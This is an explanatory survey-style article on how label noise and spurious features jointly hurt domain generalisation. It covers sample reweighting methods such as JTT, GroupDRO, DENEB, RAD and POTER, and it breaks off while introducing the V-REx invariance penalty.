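# How label noise and spurious features together undermine domain generalisation, and how sample reweighting has fared against them

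## Wrong labels, misleading features and unseen domains

In machine learning, domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source it has never seen. Each source is called a domain, or in some papers an environment, and its data share a look or a set of conditions. A domain might be a hospital with its own way of preparing tissue slides, a camera trap at a fixed spot in a forest, or sketches as opposed to photographs. The problem matters in practice because it is often infeasible to collect training data from every hospital or camera site where a model will run, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) noted in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from such settings. On all ten, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted test data than on data resembling their training set.

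Domain generalisation is harder when some training labels are wrong and when some features predict the label in the training data but not in general. Separate research communities have studied these problems, but the two are not independent. As Qiao and Low (2024) argued in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, wrong labels can push a model towards the misleading features.

### Invariant and spurious features

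A feature is anything a model can compute from its input, such as the shape of a bird's beak or the colour of the background. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every domain. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Qiao and Low give the example of camels, which usually live in the desert, so sand is a good predictor of the label "camel" but fails when a camel is on grass. Their analysis also relies on nuisance features, the many incidental details of an image that are unrelated to its class but together let a large model distinguish that image from all the others.

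The spurious correlation strength, γ, is the share of training examples whose spurious feature agrees with the true label. These examples form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. With two classes, the spurious feature does not help predict the label when γ is 0.5, and it is indistinguishable from an invariant feature on the training data when γ is 1.

### Average risk and worst-domain risk

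Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its true label and $\ell(f(x),y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of $f$ on a domain $e$ is its expected loss under that domain's distribution $P_e$:

$$\mathcal{R}_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Training has only a finite sample to work with, so it replaces the expectation with an average over the $N$ training examples:

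$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the smallest average loss on the training examples. It is ordinary training, and the baseline that specialised methods have to beat. Plain ERM ignores which domain an example came from. A common variant uses equally many examples from each domain at every training step, so that large domains don't outweigh small ones.

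The formal target of domain generalisation is different. Qiao and Low write it as the worst-domain risk,

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathcal{R}_e(f)$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}$ contains every domain of interest, including those missing from the training set. Nobody can minimise this quantity directly, because some of the terms in the maximum are unavailable. Every method therefore rests on an assumption about what the missing domains share with the ones at hand.

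### New domains and new proportions

Koh and colleagues treat both training and test data as mixtures of components, with $P^{\mathrm{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{train}}P_d$ for the training set and weights $q_d^{\mathrm{test}}$ for the test set. In domain shift, the two mixtures have no component in common, as when a model is trained on some hospitals and tested on another. In subpopulation shift, every component of the test data also occurs in training, but the proportions differ. Subpopulation shift can still be difficult. In one of their examples, a model that classified land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, although its training data covered both.

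Researchers usually measure performance under domain shift by average accuracy on the unseen domain. On a benchmark with four domains, they usually hold out each one in turn, train on the other three and average the four results. For subpopulation shift, they usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles least well. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a high average can hide poor accuracy on one group. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, an ERM model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

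The measure changes because a domain under subpopulation shift is a mixture of groups, $P_e=\sum_g\pi_g^eQ_g$, where $Q_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $\pi_g^e$ its share of domain $e$. The risk on a domain is then a weighted average of the risks on its groups, so no domain can be worse than its worst group, and the worst-domain risk becomes $\max_g\mathcal{R}_g(f)$. For domain shift, the usual measure fits the theory less well. Qiao and Low state their goal as a maximum over domains but report an average over held-out domains on the domain-shift benchmarks, and a method can raise that average while doing worse on one domain.

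Some real problems involve both shifts. The satellite benchmark in *WILDS*, for example, tests on later years than those in the training set (new domains) and on the same regions (groups already seen in training).

In-domain accuracy is measured on held-out data from the training domains, and out-of-domain accuracy on a domain not used in training. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) object in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that domain-generalisation papers often report only out-of-domain accuracy, even though a deployed model commonly has to do well on both.

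### How labels go wrong

The noise level, η, is the probability that a wrong label has replaced the true one. Write $\tilde y$ for the label in the dataset. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, describe the process by a table of probabilities, $T_{ij}=p(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$, the chance that an example of class $i$ carries the label $j$. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes:

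$$T_{ii}=1-\eta,\qquad T_{ij}=\frac{\eta}{c-1}\quad(i\neq j)$$

for $c$ classes. Asymmetric noise concentrates them on easily confused classes, so that a dog is more likely to carry the label "cat" than "fish". In the extreme case, pair noise, all the errors in a class go to a single other class. Wang and colleagues used noise of this sort on handwritten digits, flipping 30% of the labels within the pairs 0 and 6, 1 and 7, 3 and 5, and 4 and 9.

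The same η affects labels differently under symmetric and pair noise. With seven classes and η = 0.25, symmetric noise gives each wrong class about 4% of the labels, and the true class would remain the most common label until η reached 6/7. Under pair noise, it would remain so only until η reached 1/2. With two classes and the same η for both, there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of noise are identical.

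Neither model is very realistic. Both assume that every example within a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, but people mostly mislabel the confusing ones. Song and colleagues report a statistical test of this assumption on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing pictures from online shops, which rejected it with a p-value below $10^{-21250}$. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk relabel two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that human errors cause difficulties that synthetic ones do not. Good results on injected symmetric noise, the usual test in this field, are therefore weaker evidence of how well a method handles human error than they seem.

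Wrong labels can come from non-expert workers, from the text around a web image, or from experts when an image is hard to classify. Song and colleagues add deliberate tampering, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adds ambiguous radiology reports and the output of language models. Qiao and Low take a broader view, in which unpredictability behaves like label noise when the input lacks the information needed to determine the class, even if nobody made a mistake.

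How common is it? The figure most often repeated is 8% to 38.5%. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, give it as an estimate for "real-world data", citing Song and colleagues. The survey's own table shows where the range comes from, and it is four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
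| ANIMAL-10N | online images of ten easily confused animals | 8.0% |
| Food-101N | food images labelled by search keyword | 18.4% |
| WebVision | images from Flickr and Google searches | 20.0% |
| Clothing1M | clothing images from online shops | 38.5% |

Researchers use these datasets to study label noise because they contain a lot of it, so the range applies to cheap labels from the web and is not a base rate for data in general. The same table puts MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at approximately zero, which is too low. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification* gives a noise level of roughly 5% for real-world datasets and notes, citing 2021 work by Northcutt and colleagues, that even MNIST and ImageNet contain non-negligible errors. The figures for crowdsourced labels are firmer, because Wei and colleagues could check theirs against the original CIFAR labels. The survey lists noise levels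 of 9.0%, 18.0% and 40.2% for the three versions of their CIFAR-10 labels.

A fair estimate of label noise is therefore about 5% in carefully built datasets and anywhere from 8% to 40% in cheaply built ones. Qiao and Low, like Dai and colleagues, inject noise at 10% and 25%, which correspond to a curated dataset of poor quality and a fairly typical scraped one.

### Memorisation

A model memorises an example when it fits that example using details that do not carry over to any other. Large networks have ample capacity to do this. Song and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a deep network can fit an entire training set with any fraction of its labels corrupted, and that it then generalises poorly. Data augmentation, dropout and other common remedies for overfitting narrow the gap between training on noisy labels and training on clean ones, but do not close it.

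A model that relies on a spurious feature can memorise correctly labelled examples that contradict that feature, just as it can memorise wrongly labelled ones. The Waterbirds result is consistent with this. The ERM model that scored 60.0% on its worst group at test time had classified every training image in every group correctly, so it had fitted the rare training images without learning enough that applied to new ones.

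### A running example

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, 950 show the bird on the expected background (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds) and 50 show it on the opposite one, so γ = 0.95. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels gives η = 0.10, and we assume that this flips exactly 10% of the labels in each group. The groups are still defined by the true label.

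| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (expected background) | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Minority (other background) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

### The benchmarks

Three of the standard datasets have a known, measurable spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues built one of them, ColoredMNIST, for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour is the misleading feature. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes it, the class label is flipped with probability 0.25, and the digit is then coloured red or green so that colour agrees with the resulting label 80% of the time in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Shape agrees with that label 75% of the time in every domain, so an invariant model can score at most 75%. Because colour is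 chosen after the flip, the label noise is tied to the spurious feature, and colour agrees with the digit's true class only 65% and 70% of the time in the two training domains.

The running example is modelled on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The training set has 4,795 images, with 95% of each kind of bird on the expected background. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

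The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. A single γ describes this dataset badly because gender predicts hair colour much better for men than for women. By Qiao and Low's group counts, about 98% of the men are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond.

The other six datasets offer a change of domain and no labelled spurious feature:

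- PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, divided into photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS combines four photographic datasets by different research teams, 10,729 images in all, with five classes in common.
- OfficeHome covers 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs, about 15,500 images.
- TerraIncognita consists of 24,788 camera-trap pictures of wild animals in ten classes, and its four domains are four camera locations.
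- DomainNet spans 345 classes and six styles, from quick drawings to real photographs. Dai and colleagues used 15 of the classes.
- SVIRO contains synthetic pictures of car interiors, with seven classes for what occupies the seats. Dai and colleagues used four of its ten vehicles.

These six surely contain misleading features as well. Images from a fixed camera, for example, always show the same patch of ground. No one has recorded these features image by image, so γ is unknown and there is no minority group on which to measure accuracy. The labels are also noisy before experimenters add any errors. Dai and colleagues show PACS images with wrong or unreadable content, and Wang and colleagues note natural label noise in domain-generalisation benchmarks more widely. On such data η counts only the errors that the experimenters added. If a method gains accuracy there under injected noise, the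 benchmark score does not show whether the gain comes from less reliance on spurious features or simply from better handling of wrong labels.

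## 2017 to 2024: Reweighting by loss, and two opposite rules for hard examples

Sample reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so that training minimises

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_w(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)$$

instead of the plain average. A weight of 0 removes an example, and a weight of 5 has the same effect on the sum as five copies of it. Choosing the weights would be easy for someone who knew which labels were wrong and which examples belonged to the minority group. Usually nobody knows either, so from about 2017 researchers used the loss as a guide. Those who worked on noisy labels gave less weight to examples with a high loss, because their labels were probably wrong. Those who worked on spurious features gave such examples more weight, because they probably belonged to a neglected group.

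### Low loss as a sign of a correct label

The noisy-label rule relies on the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks able to memorise noise still tend to learn simple patterns first. Well-tuned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, made the networks fit noise less well without reducing how well they generalised on real data.

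A calculation suggests why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random. For any feature that identifies the true class, 90% of the examples push the network towards using it correctly and 10% push the other way. The net push is 80% as strong as with clean labels (in general, 1 − 2η times as strong, where η is the fraction of wrong labels). The other examples don't help the network fit a wrong label, however, so it has to memorise each mislabelled example individually. Early in training, therefore, the loss falls on correctly labelled examples and stays high on mislabelled ones. The small-loss rule treats examples with low loss at this stage as correctly labelled. It stops working once the network has memorised the wrong labels, because their loss is then low as well.

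An early way to turn the rule into weights was self-paced learning. It chooses the model and a set of weights $v_i$ between 0 and 1 together, by minimising

$$\sum_i v_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i v_i$$

Each example contributes $v_i(\ell_i-\lambda)$, so the best choice is $v_i=1$ when the loss is below $\lambda$ and $v_i=0$ when it is above. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$ and how it changes during training. *MentorNet* (2017) replaced this hand-made schedule with a second neural network, trained jointly with the classifier, that computes each example's weight from its label, its recent losses and the stage of training.

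A network that picks its own training examples can keep repeating an early mistake. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han and colleagues therefore trained two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network learns from them. The share of examples they keep after $t$ epochs (passes through the data) is

$$R(t)=1-\tau\min\left(\frac{t}{T_k},1\right)$$

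where $\tau$ is an estimate of the noise level and $T_k$ sets how quickly the share falls. At first the networks keep everything, since they have not memorised anything yet.

Ren and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018). They noted that loss-based methods contradicted each other, because work on noisy labels favoured low losses while work on rare classes favoured high ones. They used a small validation set with clean labels to decide which examples were useful. A small training step on example $i$ lowers the validation loss in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, so they set

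$$w_i\propto\max\left(0,\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell_i\right)$$

and an example counts only if learning from it also helps on the clean set. This requires someone to verify labels. It also requires a clean set with enough minority examples, because a clean set that is 95% majority would mostly reward whatever helps the majority.

The loss-based version is still in use. Wang and colleagues train for a short warm-up period, then fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. They keep the labels in the low-loss cluster and reconsider the others, but warn that a high loss may come from a change of domain rather than a wrong label.

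### High loss as a sign of a neglected group

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test a method called GroupDRO. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst case over a set of distributions. In GroupDRO the distributions are the groups, and the goal is the model with the lowest worst-group risk. The method needs a group label for every training example. It gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$, starts with equal weights and updates them during training:

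$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp\left(s\,\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_g(f)\right)}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\exp\left(s\,\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{g'}(f)\right)}$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_g$ is the current average loss on group $g$ and $s$ is a small step size. A gradient step on $\sum_g q_g\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_g(f)$ then updates the model.

Because the update is exponential, a group's weight depends on its accumulated loss. Suppose $s$ = 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 1.30 while another's stays at 0.05. After 100 updates the first group has 3.5 times the weight of the second, and after 300 updates it has 43 times. In practice the extra weight should bring the first group's loss down well before then.

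Group labels are expensive, so in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used them only on a validation set, to choose the method's settings. They trained an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, collected the examples it got wrong, and trained a second model with those examples repeated several times in the training data. They reasoned that a model's early errors fall mainly on examples that contradict the spurious feature.

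On the standard benchmarks, with no added noise, JTT and GroupDRO both had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.6% for ERM, 83.8% for JTT and 90.6% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the figures are 47.7%, 81.5% and 89.3%.

### Why weights lose their effect, and what restores it

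These gains depend on keeping the network from fitting its training set perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights affected a deep network early in training, but that the effect faded over successive epochs.

Consider two classes with labels −1 and +1. The margin $m$ of an example is its label times the model's output, so it is positive when the model is right and large when the model is confident. For a well-fitted example the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight gives

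$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 19 thus has the same effect as subtracting ln 19, or about 2.9, from the margin. This is a large change when typical margins are around 3. But a network that classifies every example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs, and when the margins reach 100, a shift of 2.9 hardly moves the decision boundary. In the extreme case, which theorists had already proved for linear classifiers, gradient descent on perfectly separable data ends up with the same boundary for any set of positive weights.

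Early stopping helps because training ends while the margins are still small enough for the example weights to matter. A strong L2 penalty helps because it discourages large parameters, which limits the margins. Some loss then remains on the training data, and the weights affect how it is distributed across examples. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not.

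GroupDRO had the same weakness. With ordinary regularisation, it fitted every training group almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss left to upweight. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with early stopping or a stronger L2 penalty and reported gains in worst-group accuracy of 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. JTT needs early stopping because a first model that had memorised the training set would make no errors to upweight.

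The effect of setting an example's weight to exactly 0 does not fade with longer training, because the example never influences the model. Discarding examples is therefore a stronger intervention than upweighting them, and a mistake is harder to undo.

### The 140 errors

The two rules conflict in the running example. Suppose a model trained on the 1,000 photographs has learned only the background, so it answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It is then right whenever the background matches the label in the dataset.

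| Photographs | Number | Background matches the given label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 855 | yes |
| Majority, wrong label | 95 | no |
| Minority, correct label | 45 | no |
| Minority, wrong label | 5 | yes |

The model's predictions disagree with the given labels on 140 photographs. Of these, 45 are correctly labelled minority images, which are the only evidence that the background is misleading, and 95 are majority images with wrong labels. The model's loss depends only on the background and the given label, so it is equally high for both kinds, and no loss threshold can separate them.

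Upweighting the 140 errors, as JTT does, puts 68% of the extra weight on the 95 that have wrong labels. With clean labels, a weight of 19 on the 50 minority images would balance them against the 950 majority images. Giving the 140 errors that weight puts 51% of the total weight on wrong labels (1,810 of 3,520 units). A weight of 6 is much less harmful because it keeps 66% of the total on correct labels, while making the background almost useless for predicting the given label (860 units agree with it and 840 do not). Upweighting can therefore help even with these noisy labels, but the right weight depends on the noise level.

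Discarding the errors leaves 860 photographs. Only 5 of them are minority images, and all 5 are mislabelled. The background now matches the given label in every photograph, so a model can fit them all using the background alone.

GroupDRO has the same problem if its groups are based on the given labels. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" would count as a waterbird on land, and the two minority groups would together contain the same 140 photographs. This may partly explain why GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% at 30% noise in Jo and colleagues' tests.

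Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested both rules on data with label noise and spurious features. Their datasets included a ten-class version of coloured MNIST, in which colour contradicted the digit in 1% of the examples, and a version of CIFAR-10 with image corruptions, such as blur, as the spurious feature. They set the noise level to 10%, but drew each replacement label from all ten classes, so only about 9% of the labels were wrong. The accuracies below are on test data without the spurious correlation.

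| Method | Treatment of hard examples | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| Learning from Failure | more weight | 29.9% | 24.5% |
| JTT | more weight | 63.2% | 23.8% |
| Co-teaching | discard | 41.9% | 25.1% |
| DivideMix | ignore their labels | 20.5% | 18.9% |

Learning from Failure, a 2020 method, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives most weight to examples on which the biased model has a much higher loss than the main model. On coloured MNIST it did worse than ERM, whereas JTT did much better. The number of classes may explain why JTT coped. With symmetric noise over ten classes, the true class can remain the most common label even after heavy upweighting, so the two-class example is a harsher case.

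Ahn and Yun also counted which examples survived the noisy-label methods. On coloured MNIST, these methods removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 mislabelled images, but also the valuable minority images. When Ahn and Yun gave the minority images 50 times their normal weight during training, the methods removed the mislabelled images and kept the minority. This required knowing which images belonged to the minority, which nobody knows in practice, but it suggested that training should emphasise the minority before removing noise.

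Label noise caused a more severe failure on two-class data. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested a method called SELF in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. SELF retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using the misclassified examples with the highest loss, balanced between classes. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% with clean labels to 7.6% at 10% noise and 0.7% at 30%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the retrained layer gave the wrong answer almost every time on at least one group.

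A noise-robust loss function would not have solved this. The predictions of a model trained with one differ from the wrong labels, which puts the mislabelled examples in the set of errors.

### Signals that separate wrong labels from rare examples

This problem can be avoided if the model has learned something about the bird as well as the background. Suppose the bird contributes $a$ to the margin when it supports the given label and $-a$ when it does not, and the background contributes $b$ or $-b$ in the same way. The background is the spurious feature and has the larger effect, so $b>a>0$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the four kinds of photograph have the following margins and losses. The last column gives the entropy of the prediction, which does not depend on the given label and is high when the model is unsure.

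| Photographs | Margin | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | $a+b=3$ | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Minority, wrong label | $b-a=1$ | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Minority, correct label | $a-b=-1$ | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Majority, wrong label | $-(a+b)=-3$ | 3.05 | 0.19 |

The mislabelled majority images now have the highest loss, because neither the bird nor the background matches the label. Correctly labelled minority images have the next highest loss, because only the background doesn't match.

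*DORO* (2021), short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, relies on such a difference in loss. Zhai and colleagues had found that DRO without group labels performed poorly and was unstable on large datasets, partly because of outliers. One common version of DRO minimises the average loss over the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. DORO first discards the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest loss and then applies DRO to the rest. It was more accurate and more stable than DRO in their experiments.

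In the running example with these margins, $\varepsilon$ = 0.10 would remove the 95 mislabelled majority images and 5 correctly labelled minority ones. The other 40 minority images would then be the hardest examples left, which is what DRO needs. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, however, 45 mislabelled majority images would remain and have the highest losses, and with $\varepsilon$ = 0.14 no correctly labelled minority images would be left. The method therefore needs a good estimate of the noise level and a model that has learned something about the bird. If $a$ is 0, the 140 errors all have the same loss, and on average 68% of those left after the removal are mislabelled.

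Ahn and Yun's own method, DENEB, relies on entropy. It has three steps:

1. Train a first model mainly on low-loss examples, to make it depend on the spurious feature. In the running example these are the 860 photographs that would ruin a final model.
2. Compute the entropy of the first model's prediction for each image, and sample images for the final model in proportion to it.
3. Train the final model on these samples with an existing method for noisy labels. The published results use generalised cross-entropy, a loss that limits the pull of examples whose given label the model finds unlikely.

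With the entropies in the table, this sampling would raise the minority share from 5% to 14%. The noise level would stay at 10%, because the sampling ignores the given label and both groups contain the same proportion of wrong labels. JTT raises both the minority share and the noise level. Entropy sampling couldn't pick out the minority photographs if the model used only the background, since the model would then be equally confident about every photograph.

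DENEB's use of entropy worked best where the spurious feature was a plain colour. On the coloured MNIST data it reached 91.8%, against 63.2% for JTT. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On BAR, a set of photographs of human actions in which the place is the spurious feature, it scored 62.3% against 54.4% for ERM. On a set of faces in which age is the spurious feature for classifying gender, it scored 75.2% against 71.4%. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 data with 1% minority examples it scored 26.1% against 25.4%, a difference within the variation between runs.

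In 2022, Oh and colleagues used a similar signal in their method, END, which selects examples by the uncertainty of a noise-resistant model. In the results that Stromberg and colleagues quote, END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 82.8% with clean labels to 81.8% at 30% noise. On clean data, however, it was about 10 points below SELF.

### When the group annotations are wrong

Methods that use group labels can also fail when those labels are wrong, even if every class label is right. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They use "domain" to mean the value of the spurious feature, such as land or water, which is not its usual meaning in this field.

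They analysed two simple ways to balance groups. Downsampling removes majority examples until all groups are equally large, and upweighting multiplies each group's loss by the inverse of its size. With unlimited data the two lead to the same model. If a share $p$ of the background annotations is wrong, the share of examples that appear to belong to the minority is

$$m_p=(1-p)(1-\gamma)+p\gamma$$

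and the true minority share after balancing is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(1-p)(1-\gamma)}{m_p}+\frac{p(1-\gamma)}{1-m_p}\right]$$

For γ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.10, $m_p$ is 0.14. In 1,000 photographs with correct class labels, 140 would appear to be minority images, but 95 of those would actually belong to the majority. Balancing would produce a training set with 16% true minority images instead of 50%. With $p$ = 0.05, the share would be only 25%.

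Stromberg and colleagues proved that worst-group accuracy under both methods falls steadily as $p$ grows and reaches the ERM level at $p$ = 0.5. The proof assumes unlimited data, two classes, two backgrounds, a squared loss and groups that differ only in their means. Their experiments on real data agreed with the trend. On CelebA, raising the annotation noise from 0% to 20% lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 78.8% with downsampling and to 78.7% with upweighting. On Waterbirds the noise had almost no effect, because they retrained the last layer on validation data in which each kind of bird already appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

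Their alternative, RAD, does not use the annotations. It trains a linear classifier on a network's features with a strong L1 penalty, which forces the classifier to use very few of them. RAD assumes that these few will be the spurious ones, so it treats the classifier's errors as minority examples, upweights them and retrains the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 83.5% with an L1 penalty on the first classifier and 68.4% with an L2 penalty.

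According to the paper's abstract, RAD overtakes methods that use annotations once noise reaches 5%, but the detailed results are more mixed. At 5% noise on CelebA, RAD beat upweighting (82.6%) but was slightly behind downsampling (84.1%), and on coloured MNIST it was behind both. At 10% noise, it beat both methods on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a text dataset.

Another option is to use fewer annotations. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, estimates the spurious feature from 10 hand-annotated examples per group. It still outperformed its baseline when 20% of the experts' annotations were wrong. Errors that the experimenters introduced after the estimation step reduced worst-group accuracy more.

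### Repairing labels and using a clean reference

RAD avoids wrong background annotations, but like JTT it selects misclassified examples, so wrong class labels still distort its selection. In the label-spreading paper, Stromberg and colleagues therefore repaired the class labels before running RAD, by replacing each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If all the neighbours belong to the same true class and their label errors are independent, a vote among 11 neighbours at 20% noise gives the wrong label about 1% of the time.

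The repair worked well, but only the data for retraining the last layer were noisy, and the features came from a network trained on clean labels. Jo and colleagues later tested the same method with noise throughout training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with their own method, POTER, in the last row.

| Method | Noisy labels in | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
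| RAD | last-layer data | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD with neighbour repair | last-layer data | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| RAD with neighbour repair | all training data | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | all training data | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

At 30% noise, the repair method scored 18 points lower when the whole training set was noisy. Each team used its own implementation, so other differences may have contributed. But clean features clearly seem to account for much of the method's earlier performance.

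The repair also relies on wrong labels being scattered. Jo and colleagues added label noise only to the minority groups and raised the share of wrong labels there from 10% to 60%. On Waterbirds, the repair method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60% noise, most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", so a vote among similar images tends to confirm the error. POTER's worst-group accuracy was still 78.3% at that noise level.

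POTER does not use the loss at all. It starts from a validation set with clean labels and group annotations and takes the minority images as a reference. For each class it then computes an optimal transport plan, which is the cheapest way to turn the training images with that label into the reference images, where the cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features. Solving this problem also gives a number $f_i$ for each training image, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image counted slightly more. The weights are

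$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

where a larger $\tau$, here a smoothing parameter, makes them more equal. A training image gets a high weight if it resembles the minority images of its given class.

This weighting addresses both spurious features and label noise. A typical waterbird on water gets a low weight because its background differs from that of the reference, which consists of waterbirds on land. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" shares the reference's background, so it gets a low weight only if the features capture the bird itself well enough. Jo and colleagues took their features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. On the standard Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land received 10.2 times the average weight, landbirds on water 6.3 times, and landbirds on land 0.3 times.

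On CelebA, POTER's worst-group accuracy fell further, from 90.4% with clean labels to 78.2% at 30% noise, although it stayed 8 points ahead of the repair method.

The clean reference is a considerable advantage. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 minority images with verified labels, while the whole training set has only 240 minority images. A last layer could be trained directly on those clean images, but Jo and colleagues' main comparison under label noise does not include this baseline. Their results are good evidence that similarity to a clean reference is a better guide than loss when labels are noisy, but weaker evidence that reweighting the noisy data is the best use of such a reference.

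## 2019 to 2022: Invariance penalties and the conditions they need

Loss-based reweighting treats training examples individually, whereas invariance penalties compare whole domains. The penalties therefore require domain labels but not group labels. They assume that a spurious feature, unlike an invariant one, predicts the label better in some training domains than in others.

### From equal predictions to a penalty

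Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features and let $w$ be a classifier that uses them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination invariant if the same $w$ has the lowest possible risk in every domain at once. For the squared loss and the usual classification loss, this means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every domain where they occur. IRM looks for the invariant combination with the lowest total risk:

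$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e\mathcal{R}_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\mathcal{R}_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

This is hard to solve because every constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues reached a practical version in three steps:

1. They replaced the constraints with a penalty for how far $w$ is from the best classifier in each domain. The distance between the two classifiers is a poor measure, because when $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ has no such jump, and for a convex loss it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.
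2. They fixed $w$. Otherwise a model could shrink $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ by the same factor, which removes the penalty without changing a single prediction.
3. They showed that for linear classifiers the fixed $w$ can be the number 1. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself.

The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[\mathcal{R}_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}\mathcal{R}_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

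The IRMv1 penalty is zero if multiplying all the model's outputs by a common factor would not lower the risk in any domain. It therefore favours a model whose overall confidence is right in each domain separately.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, V-REx, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It is the variance of the risks across the $m$ training domains:

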